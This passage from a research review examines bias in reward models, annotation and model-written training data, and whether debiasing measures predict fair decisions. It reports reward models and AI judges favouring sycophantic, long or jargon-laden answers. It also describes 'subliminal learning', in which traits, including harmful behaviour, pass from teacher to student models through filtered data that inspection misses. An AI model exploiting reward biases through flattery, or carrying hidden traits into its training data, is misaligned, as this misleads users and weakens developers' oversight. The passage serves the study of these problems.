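averaged over all the pairs. The model never learns why a judge chose an answer, so it can raise the score of anything that chosen answers tend to have in common.

Fitting scores to judges' choices can turn a moderate preference into an absolute one. Suppose judges choose an answer with bullet points 65.5% of the time, and the answers don't differ in any other consistent way. The best-fitting bonus for bullet points is log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. An answer with bullet points will then score higher than an otherwise equal answer without them, so a program that picks the higher score will choose it every time.

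### Five features that raise scores

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured how strongly preference models favour five features of an answer: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They tested four reward models trained on the same public data and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

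For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

The study uses two measures. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the answer with the stronger feature in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ record the human majority's choice in the same way. For N pairs,

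skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model prefers the answer with the stronger feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. The two can differ greatly. If people prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it in the other 50, people and the model both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The language models used as judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

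Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These imbalances could teach a model to favour both features. In the test pairs, however, people chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did (89.5% of the time), so structure is a poor example of a model departing from human taste.

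To reduce the biases, the researchers used a form of counterfactual augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. Average miscalibration fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

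The averages hide large differences between the features, which the table shows in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

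Miscalibration clearly decreased only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had originally favoured the feature no more often than people did, so the new training probably made them avoid it too much. A developer who penalises a feature without checking how often people want it can therefore replace one bias with its opposite.

The human verdicts are also uncertain. The researchers scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous verdict and 2/3 for a two-to-one verdict. For length, the average was 71.9%, which implies that only about 16% of the verdicts were unanimous. Different judges might have reversed many of the verdicts, so some of the measured miscalibration is probably disagreement among people. For vagueness, the researchers judged the answers themselves because the questions required expertise. They agreed more often, but the largest improvement, which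 was in vagueness, was therefore measured against their own judgments.

### African American Language in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models judge answers equally well in White Mainstream English and African American Language. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and used rules of grammar and pronunciation to translate all three into African American Language. They assumed the same answer would still be preferred after translation.

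All 17 models chose the preferred answer less often after the text was translated from White Mainstream English into African American Language. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven for the worst-affected models, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal when the text was in White Mainstream English, but preferred the answer that revealed the PIN when the text was in African American Language.

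The researchers also compared the scores of the same answer in both dialects. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by its typical variation. Every model gave higher average scores to answers in White Mainstream English, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. This was true even when the prompt was in African American Language.

Results on human-written texts were much less consistent. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets with human translations, six models significantly favoured White Mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts, so the models were scoring an unfamiliar kind of input. The automatic translations were also unusual. Speakers of the dialect had rated similar ones only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload", so the models may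 have been penalising odd spelling as well as the dialect.

The experiment can't show whether the lower accuracy came from prejudice among annotators or from a shortage of examples. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets, which could have lowered accuracy even if every annotator had been fair.

### Whose opinions score highly

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers that different groups gave in surveys. One source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from American opinion polls and answers from 60 demographic groups. Yang gave each model a question with each possible answer and turned the scores into percentages with the formula

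share of answer c = e^r(q, c) / Σ e^r(q, c′)

where the sum covers all the answers to question q. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. A model's alignment with a group is then the average over all questions of

1 − (distance between the model's shares and the group's) / (largest possible distance)

An alignment of 1 means that the shares match exactly. On PRISM, a set of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the model. The order of the groups by alignment was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and the models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

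A model can have high alignment with a group without sharing its opinions. Suppose a group's answers on a four-point scale are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Under the distance Yang uses for such scales, a model that scores every answer equally has an alignment of 0.83, while one that puts all its weight on the group's most popular answer has 0.67. Reward models with nearly equal scores would therefore align best with the groups whose members are most divided, whatever they believe. This could explain part of the consistent ranking, and a comparison with a model that always gives equal scores would show how much.

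Yang also tested for stereotypes. One example describes a Christian man and a Muslim man fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without further information, the correct answer is "unknown". The models showed no common pattern. Beaver never chose "unknown" on this test, while Pythia-1B, a small model, strongly favoured it. On another test, UltraRM preferred stereotypes to their opposites for every group, but some of the weaker models chose nonsensical answers about as often as they chose stereotypes or their opposites.

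Yang tried three ways of asking reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, but most models matched the group better without such instructions. Because most of the data dates from 2024, newer reward models may respond differently.

### Whose judgment should count

Every error rate in these studies depends on human judgment. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute some of the reward models' biases to human choices in the training data, but use other human choices as the standard of correctness. That is reasonable if the second set of judges was more careful or saw a cleaner comparison, but a majority of judges can still be wrong about which answer is better.

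Some researchers propose consulting the people a text affects. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of targeted communities label hate speech about them, and Mire and colleagues want speakers of African American Language to decide how models handle it. They are more likely than outsiders to recognise a friendly greeting or a disguised insult. But labelling hate speech repeatedly exposes people to abuse, so Muhumuza and colleagues also ask for fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

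Members of a community also disagree with each other. The Moroccan annotators in the Arabic dataset shared a nationality, a country of birth and a dialect, yet one marked 33.2% of the comments as sexist and another 55.3%. All of them did well on a set of clear cases, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. A developer who relies on annotators from one community still needs a rule for settling their disagreements.

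Another proposal is to choose the panel openly, for example by deciding how many of its members should belong to each group. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, changing the composition of such a panel altered 14% of toxicity verdicts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to add a minority's rules to those of the majority, but the added rules can only make a text count as less safe. This helps a group whose complaints the majority ignores, but not speakers of a dialect whose harmless texts the majority already flags.

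Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue that labels should depend on what a message does instead of which words it contains. A slur can be an insult from a stranger and a sign of affection between friends. The researchers tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on pairs of messages that look alike but differ in purpose. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated harmful from harmless messages less accurately than an individual native speaker. These results do not show that a system designed around purpose would do better.

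Much of the dispute depends on whether annotators disagree about meaning or about values. If someone mistakes a greeting in an unfamiliar dialect for a threat, it makes little sense to treat that label as a legitimate perspective, and a speaker of the dialect should be able to overrule it. If two people understand an insult in the same way but differ on whether it amounts to hatred, neither has made a factual mistake. Muhumuza and colleagues studied posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and others "offensive", and compared the words they had highlighted to justify their labels. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, both people had highlighted substantially the same words. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators have different thresholds for hatred, but two people can also highlight the same reclaimed slur and understand it differently.

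In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) observe that most fairness evaluations describe differences without specifying what ought to happen. A developer can at least keep each annotator's label and record whether the annotator knows the dialect. Anyone can then recalculate the final labels under a different rule and see how many change, which is impossible if only the majority label is kept.

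## Bias carried by text that models write

Paying people to write and judge text is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do it instead. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large model can write training examples for a smaller, cheaper one, and how a model can attempt a task many times and train on its own successful attempts. Developers usually filter the generated text before training on it. Some model-written text also enters training data by accident, because more and more web pages contain it.

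Text written by a model can carry that model's bias even when the developer's instructions are balanced. Suppose a developer asks a model for 500 biographies of nurses and 500 of surgeons without mentioning gender. If the model makes 90% of the nurses women and 85% of the surgeons men, the dataset links gender to profession. Asking for equal numbers of men and women in each profession corrects the count but doesn't remove bias from the wording. In the Bocconi University study of resumes, the wording still revealed gender after the researchers had removed direct references to it.

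Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this process "bias inheritance" in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They trained models on mixtures of real and model-written text and found that inherited bias harmed performance on tasks directly related to that bias.

### Growth, or a pull towards the model's own level

When a model's output becomes the input for the next round, bias can grow, but it doesn't have to grow without limit. Let b be the bias of the current text, m the level the model tends towards by itself, and w the influence of the current text, between 0 and 1. A simple description of the next round is

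b′ = w·b + (1 − w)·m

With m = 0.12 and w = 0.5, bias in text that starts with none rises to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.105 over three rounds. In text that starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.21, 0.165 and about 0.14.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found roughly this pattern. They had a small model, Gemma-2-2b, write five new instructions from each of 50 originals, such as one to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and repeated this for three rounds. One measure was the share of instructions that were much closer in meaning to typically male examples than to typically female ones, or the reverse. This share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least biased set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% in the most biased.

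The two sets were still far apart after three rounds, so the experiment doesn't show that they would reach the same level. A second measure, based on stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the least biased set and barely changed in the most biased set. The researchers never retrained the model, so its own level of bias couldn't change.

### Five rounds of training on biographies

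In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. This model has 0.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers then had it write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

The model wrote biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography and wrote the rest, about 52% of the text. In few-shot generation, it saw three human-written biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one.

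After each round, the model read human-written biographies it hadn't trained on and chose between two professions, such as attorney and paralegal. The researchers combined the equal-opportunity gaps, one for each profession c, into a single score, their root mean square:

score = √( (1/28) Σ gap_c² )

Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. A score of 13 means gaps are typically around 13 percentage points. One passage in the paper leaves out the square root.

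The table shows this score and the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing would score 25%. Round 0 is the model trained once on the human biographies. In the human-only control, the model kept training on those same biographies.

| Further rounds | Seeded, gap score | Seeded, MMLU | Few-shot, gap score | Few-shot, MMLU | Human-only, gap score | Human-only, MMLU |
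|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

With seeded generation, the score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the net increase in the squared gaps. The gap in favour of men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points among attorneys, and the gap in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points among nurses. The model was probably mistaking more female attorneys for paralegals and more male nurses for physicians, since those were the alternative answers.

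With few-shot generation, the score peaked at 18.82 and ended at 13.45, close to where it began. The decline from the peak was hardly an improvement in fairness, because accuracy on professions fell from 80.1% to 71.7% and the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. The gap between men and women for attorneys fell from 43.8 points in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth, possibly because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

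The starting data were balanced by profession but not by gender. Women make up about 91% of the nurses in the test data, and sampling each profession equally would leave such imbalances in the training data. The experiment therefore shows how training on model-written text can strengthen an existing link between gender and profession, but not how it could create one from gender-balanced data.

### Does fairness fail before quality?

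Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of declining quality appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since with seeded generation the gap score rose by 2.7 points while MMLU fell by only 0.2. The later rounds fit it less well. In the second and third rounds, the gap score barely moved while MMLU fell by more than six points, and the largest increase in the gap score came only after that.

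The paper also cites perplexity, which improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded runs. But the researchers measured it on the text used for training in each round. A model can predict text it wrote more easily, so this improvement doesn't show that the model's general quality held up.

The human-only control is better evidence, because its MMLU score after four further rounds was 34.57, close to the 33.82 with seeded text. Most of the loss of knowledge in the seeded runs therefore probably came from training repeatedly on biographies. The gap score, however, was 12.57 with human text and 20.37 with seeded text, so seeded text seems to have widened the gaps while doing little extra damage to general knowledge.

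Bias may increase even without a long feedback loop. In another version of the seeded experiment, each round started again from the same earlier model and trained it on text written by the latest one. The score was 17.51 after the first round and 17.92 after the fifth, so nearly all the increase came from the first exposure to model-written text.

All of these results come from one small model, and the paper gives no estimate of how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The variation could be large, since the gap for physicians in the seeded runs went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. Other tests of bias gave conflicting results in those runs. The score on SoFA, which compares how likely a model finds stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, while the share of sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs in which the model favoured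 the stereotype fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A reader could, in principle, find signs of gender bias in biographies. But in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a "student" model can acquire a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text that has no apparent connection with the trait.

In their best-known experiment, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt, or standing instruction, to love owls. It continued sequences of random numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a student, another copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the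 instruction had no such effect, and neither did putting the owl teacher's numbers in a prompt without training on them.

Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had been trained to write insecure computer code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers, some of them calling for violence, to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in the control models.

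Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer should be expected when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher has taken a small training step d, which makes it favour owls. For any set of inputs, let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step s is proportional to JᵀJ·d, so for some positive number η

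s · d = η ‖J·d‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whether the inputs are about owls or numbers. The proof covers only small steps and doesn't establish the strength of the effect. It also doesn't apply to models with different starting parameters, and in the experiments such pairs generally failed to pass on the trait. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they reportedly share starting parameters.

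*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal representations mostly in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. A trait that the model represents only weakly has no clear direction for the student to learn. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why they rarely pass traits to each other.

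### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether ordinary sentences can carry bias. A teacher model instructed to love a certain animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and the researchers removed words associated with the animal. They compared student models trained on these paraphrases with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

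| Animal | Increase in how often the student named it |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

Only two of the five traits, those involving dolphins and eagles, passed strongly. The researchers repeated the experiment for these two with sentences hostile to the animals, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The increases were about as large, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, so text that openly contradicts a trait can still pass it on.

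No person checked a full sample of the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may have contributed to the results. The significance tests also account only for variation across the 50 test questions, not between training runs.

### Is the effect an artefact of one training method?

Transfer is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that giving the teacher a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to train an existing model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

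W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, while α controls the size of the correction. The rank r limits how many directions the correction can use. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Transfer also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching system prompt and 12.9% with none, against a baseline of 8.9%.

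*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) disputed the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 different sequences, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly.

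LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it greatly reduces how much text is needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can memorise a small dataset, whereas a restricted model, or one with more examples to fit, fits the data more easily by adopting the teacher's general tendency. Their figures are close to a worst case, because they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait. Their results also don't rule out the dependence on prompts that Nief and colleagues found.

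That dependence may be less reassuring than it seems. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten student models, each trained on numbers from the one before. Owls appeared in all of the first teachers' answers, 55.6% of the first students' and 21.1% of the tenth students'. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal representations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test question. The trait faded along the chain, unlike the gender gaps in the seeded biographies, but a test of the tenth students' answers without that prompt would have missed it. The researchers picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

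### Evidence for social bias

A model's favourite animal is easy to measure but reveals little about prejudice. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they studied simplistic and want research on more complex ones.

One study, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that three open models gave more stereotyped answers about race, gender, religion and class after training on text from a biased teacher model, even though the text was filtered and didn't mention the targeted group. The size of the effect is uncertain because the main results compare each student model with itself before training, and use the training stage at which the bias was highest. A comparison with a student trained on similar text from an unbiased teacher would be fairer, because it would account for the effects of further training. The researchers made the teacher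 biased on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary model-written text passes on prejudice in this way.

### Mixing in human text and changing the teacher

Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping enough human text in the training data prevented or reduced the loss of quality from repeated training on model output. It is less clear whether this also protects fairness. The gaps still grew when nearly half of each seeded biography was human-written, but the human half always came first, so the model may have learned its own associations from the model-written endings. Adding complete human biographies could work better, but the paper didn't test this. Training on human text also adds bias, since the first round of training on human biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.32 to 13.18.

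Using a teacher built from a different base model than the student should prevent most transfer of bias through numbers, but it offers less protection with ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference for a country or religion passed between different models through filtered answers, apparently because subtle hints remained in the wording. Any student can also learn a bias that the text shows openly. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest testing the teacher for unwanted traits before using its text.

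If the teacher's own level of bias determines how biased the text ends up, balancing its instructions will achieve little by itself. Kattamuri and colleagues also tried adding gender-swapped copies in each round. On average, this reduced their measure of how unevenly a classifier predicted men and women, from 0.207 to 0.018. Swapping makes the two genders equally common almost by design, so the reduction is weak evidence that a model trained on the text would treat them equally. Filtering out stereotyped instructions lowered the same measure for one starting set but nearly doubled it for another. The three remedies that Li and colleagues tested also worked better for some tasks and types of bias than for others.

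### Testing the student

Reading the data can miss a hidden trait, so the developer also has to test the trained student. The most useful comparison is with a second student trained in the same way on text from a neutral teacher, as in the paraphrase study. Both students should be trained with the method and amount of data planned for the final system, because the same text can pass on a trait strongly under one setup and barely at all under another. The results on system prompts suggest testing with several system prompts and also without one.

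The test should also cover more than the teacher's known bias. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on text from teachers with favourite colours, animals or cities, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite did. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The study didn't cover social bias, but if a similar pattern holds there, a teacher with a stereotype about nurses could affect its student's answers about other caring jobs more than those about nurses.

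Finding bias in a student model doesn't show which part of its training data caused it. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and their training data come from. A developer that has recorded which model wrote each text can remove one model's output and retrain to see whether the bias disappears.

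## Whether less biased data gives fairer decisions

Developers usually clean training data to make the trained system's decisions fairer. They can check the result by measuring bias in the data or inside the model, which is easier than testing the decisions because it requires neither a finished system nor labelled test cases. Such a measurement can replace a test of the decisions only if it predicts how fair they will be.

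### Internal and task-level measures

Internal measures describe associations in a dataset or a model. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the vectors in a word embedding. For a word w, a list A of male words and a list B of female words, it calculates

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

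where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It then compares a list X of career words with a list Y of family words:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both lists)

If s averages 0.08 for career words and −0.06 for family words, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 1.4. An effect size of zero means that neither list leans more towards men than the other.

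Researchers often test complete language models for bias with pairs of sentences. CrowS-Pairs, for example, contrasts a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical version of it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. A score of 50 counts as unbiased, although a model that chose at random would also score about 50.

Task-level measures compare a system's results for different groups. The equal-opportunity gap is one of them, and some studies use a ratio instead:

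TPR ratio = TPR for women / TPR for men

If a system recognises 70% of female surgeons and 85% of male surgeons, the ratio of the two rates is 0.82. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

### Word associations and errors

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT predicts errors on a task. They trained embeddings, made them more or less biased, and used each version to train a new system. Some systems worked out who a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

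The researchers changed the bias in two ways. Before training the embeddings, they removed sentences that fit or contradicted a stereotype, always less than 5% of the training text. After training, they moved word vectors closer together or further apart. They then compared WEAT scores with gaps in precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate) across hundreds of models.

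No correlation held in all conditions. The clearest, a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task, appeared with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText, which also uses fragments of words. For English hate speech, higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps when the researchers moved the vectors, but with smaller gaps when they changed the training text. Cleaning the text could therefore improve WEAT scores while making the decisions less equal.

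Even the direction of the bias depended on the type of embedding. Before any changes, fastText gave precision 10 points higher on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while word2vec gave precision 4 points lower.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) found that part of the mismatch came from the word lists. When WEAT used words from the task tests, its scores had a moderate to high correlation with bias on the pronoun task, but still little or none with bias on the hate speech task. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy differed by about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

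*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that measures of bias in a model's internal representations don't necessarily correlate with measures of bias in the tasks it is used for, even after corrections for mismatched measures and noisy test data.

### Pretraining data or fine-tuning data

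Most developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, training it further on examples of their own task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed pretraining and fine-tuning separately. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to infer occupations from the scrubbed version of Bias in Bios, and to detect toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had studied.

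For occupations, the internal measure of bias was how much more probability the model gave to "she" than to "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", after correcting for each pronoun's probability with the occupation hidden. Subtracting gender directions from the model's word vectors before fine-tuning reduced this bias but hardly changed the final classifier's decisions. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies had originally used "he" as those whose biographies had used "she".

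Without any intervention, internal bias did correlate with task bias, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms in the toxicity data. Steed and colleagues suspected that the same cultural patterns appear in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. They therefore estimated

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · internal bias + β₂ · share of women in the fine-tuning data

with adjustments for the version of the model and the wording of the test sentences. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. Reducing internal bias by 0.3, about as much as the intervention had achieved for nurses, corresponded to a change of only 0.5%.

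The share of women in each occupation predicted the gaps well, but balancing the pronouns within each occupation did little to reduce them. After balancing, the pattern of gaps across occupations correlated at 0.94 with the original pattern, and the size of the gaps changed little. The correlation alone would not have shown the second result, because it could be that high even if every gap had halved. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling changes how often words occur together without changing the sentences in which they occur.

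The toxicity experiment suggests why cleaning one stage may achieve little. The table shows how closely each classifier's pattern of false positives across identity terms matched that of the original pretrained classifier. In the bottom right cell, the comparison is with the control without scrubbing instead.

| | Identity terms kept in fine-tuning data | All identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
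| Pretrained | Original pattern | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 (not significant) |

Either source was enough to produce much of the bias, and the pattern disappeared only when both were absent. The pretrained classifier judged the word "gay" on its own to be toxic, and the researchers suspect that it would do so even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The result in the lower row is less certain, because the classifier without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the original. Still, the results don't support ignoring pretraining data, because pretraining made scrubbing the fine-tuning data ineffective.

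### Repairs that retraining undoes

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) cleaned the fine-tuning data and trained a classifier on it. They then measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the model's internal representations, using a compression score that is higher when extraction is easier. They also froze the language model and retrained only the last layer on the original, uncleaned data.

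For occupations, they measured the correlation between the equal-opportunity gap and the share of women in each occupation.

| Change to the data | Compression score | Correlation, before retraining | Correlation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Copying examples of the rarer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Dropping examples of the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
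| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples seemed to be the best repair until the last layer was replaced. Orgad and colleagues call such repairs superficial because the model's representations still contained the bias. They got an even lower correlation, 0.15, when they dropped examples and trained only the last layer, which left the representations unchanged. As with LEACE, the remaining bias is a risk mainly when another developer retrains the classifier.

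The result also depends on how bias is measured. Another test compared the true occupations of men and women who had received the same predicted occupation. On this measure, the classifier trained on fewer examples was still far less biased than the untreated one after retraining, at 1.32 compared with 9.70.

On the pronoun task, gender-swapped copies had a more lasting effect. They reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 points to 2.30, and the gap rose only to 3.67 after retraining. The compression score explained 82% of the variation in this gap across models. For occupations, it explained only 5% of the variation in the correlation shown above, and 30% after retraining.

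Balancing the genders within each occupation helped in this study but not in Steed and colleagues' study, although both used RoBERTa and the same biographies. A likely reason is that Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns. Balancing stops "she" from being a clue to occupation, but once the pronouns are gone, it can only weaken subtler clues.

### Three sources of bias in toxicity detection

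Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared bias in three pretrained models with two imbalances between groups in the fine-tuning data, one in the share of comments labelled toxic and the other in the number of comments. They used about 400,000 comments from CivilComments and studied gender, race and religion.

Both imbalances correlated almost perfectly with one model's false-positive gaps, at 0.984 and 0.988. But each correlation is based on only three points, one each for gender, race and religion, so its p-value is about 0.1. Both imbalances were also largest for religion and smallest for gender, so the correlations can't separate their effects.

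The repairs are more informative. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis measured gaps between groups in false positives, true positives and ranking accuracy (how reliably a classifier scores toxic comments above harmless ones). They tested three models on three attributes, and the table shows in how many of the nine combinations all three gaps shrank.

| Repair | Cases in which all three gaps shrank | Average ranking accuracy |
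|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3% |
| Remove bias directions before fine-tuning | 1 of 9 | 84.1% |
| Add toxic examples until the toxic shares match | 2 of 9 | 82.5% |
| Add copies with the identity swapped | 6 of 9 | 85.3% |
| Swap identities and add toxic examples | 5 of 9 | 81.3% |
| Remove bias directions after fine-tuning | 5 of 9 | 49.8% |

The last repair made the classifiers useless because they gave nearly every comment the same label. This also made error rates similar across groups, so a useless classifier can look fair if it is judged only by the gap in error rates.

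Swapping identities worked best and slightly improved accuracy. Unlike resampling, it puts every group into the same sentences. But the researchers also built the test set by swapping identities, which favours this method. For race, the gaps in false positives and true positives grew in RoBERTa. Many of the original gaps were below one percentage point, so some of the changes may be noise.

### Why the studies disagree

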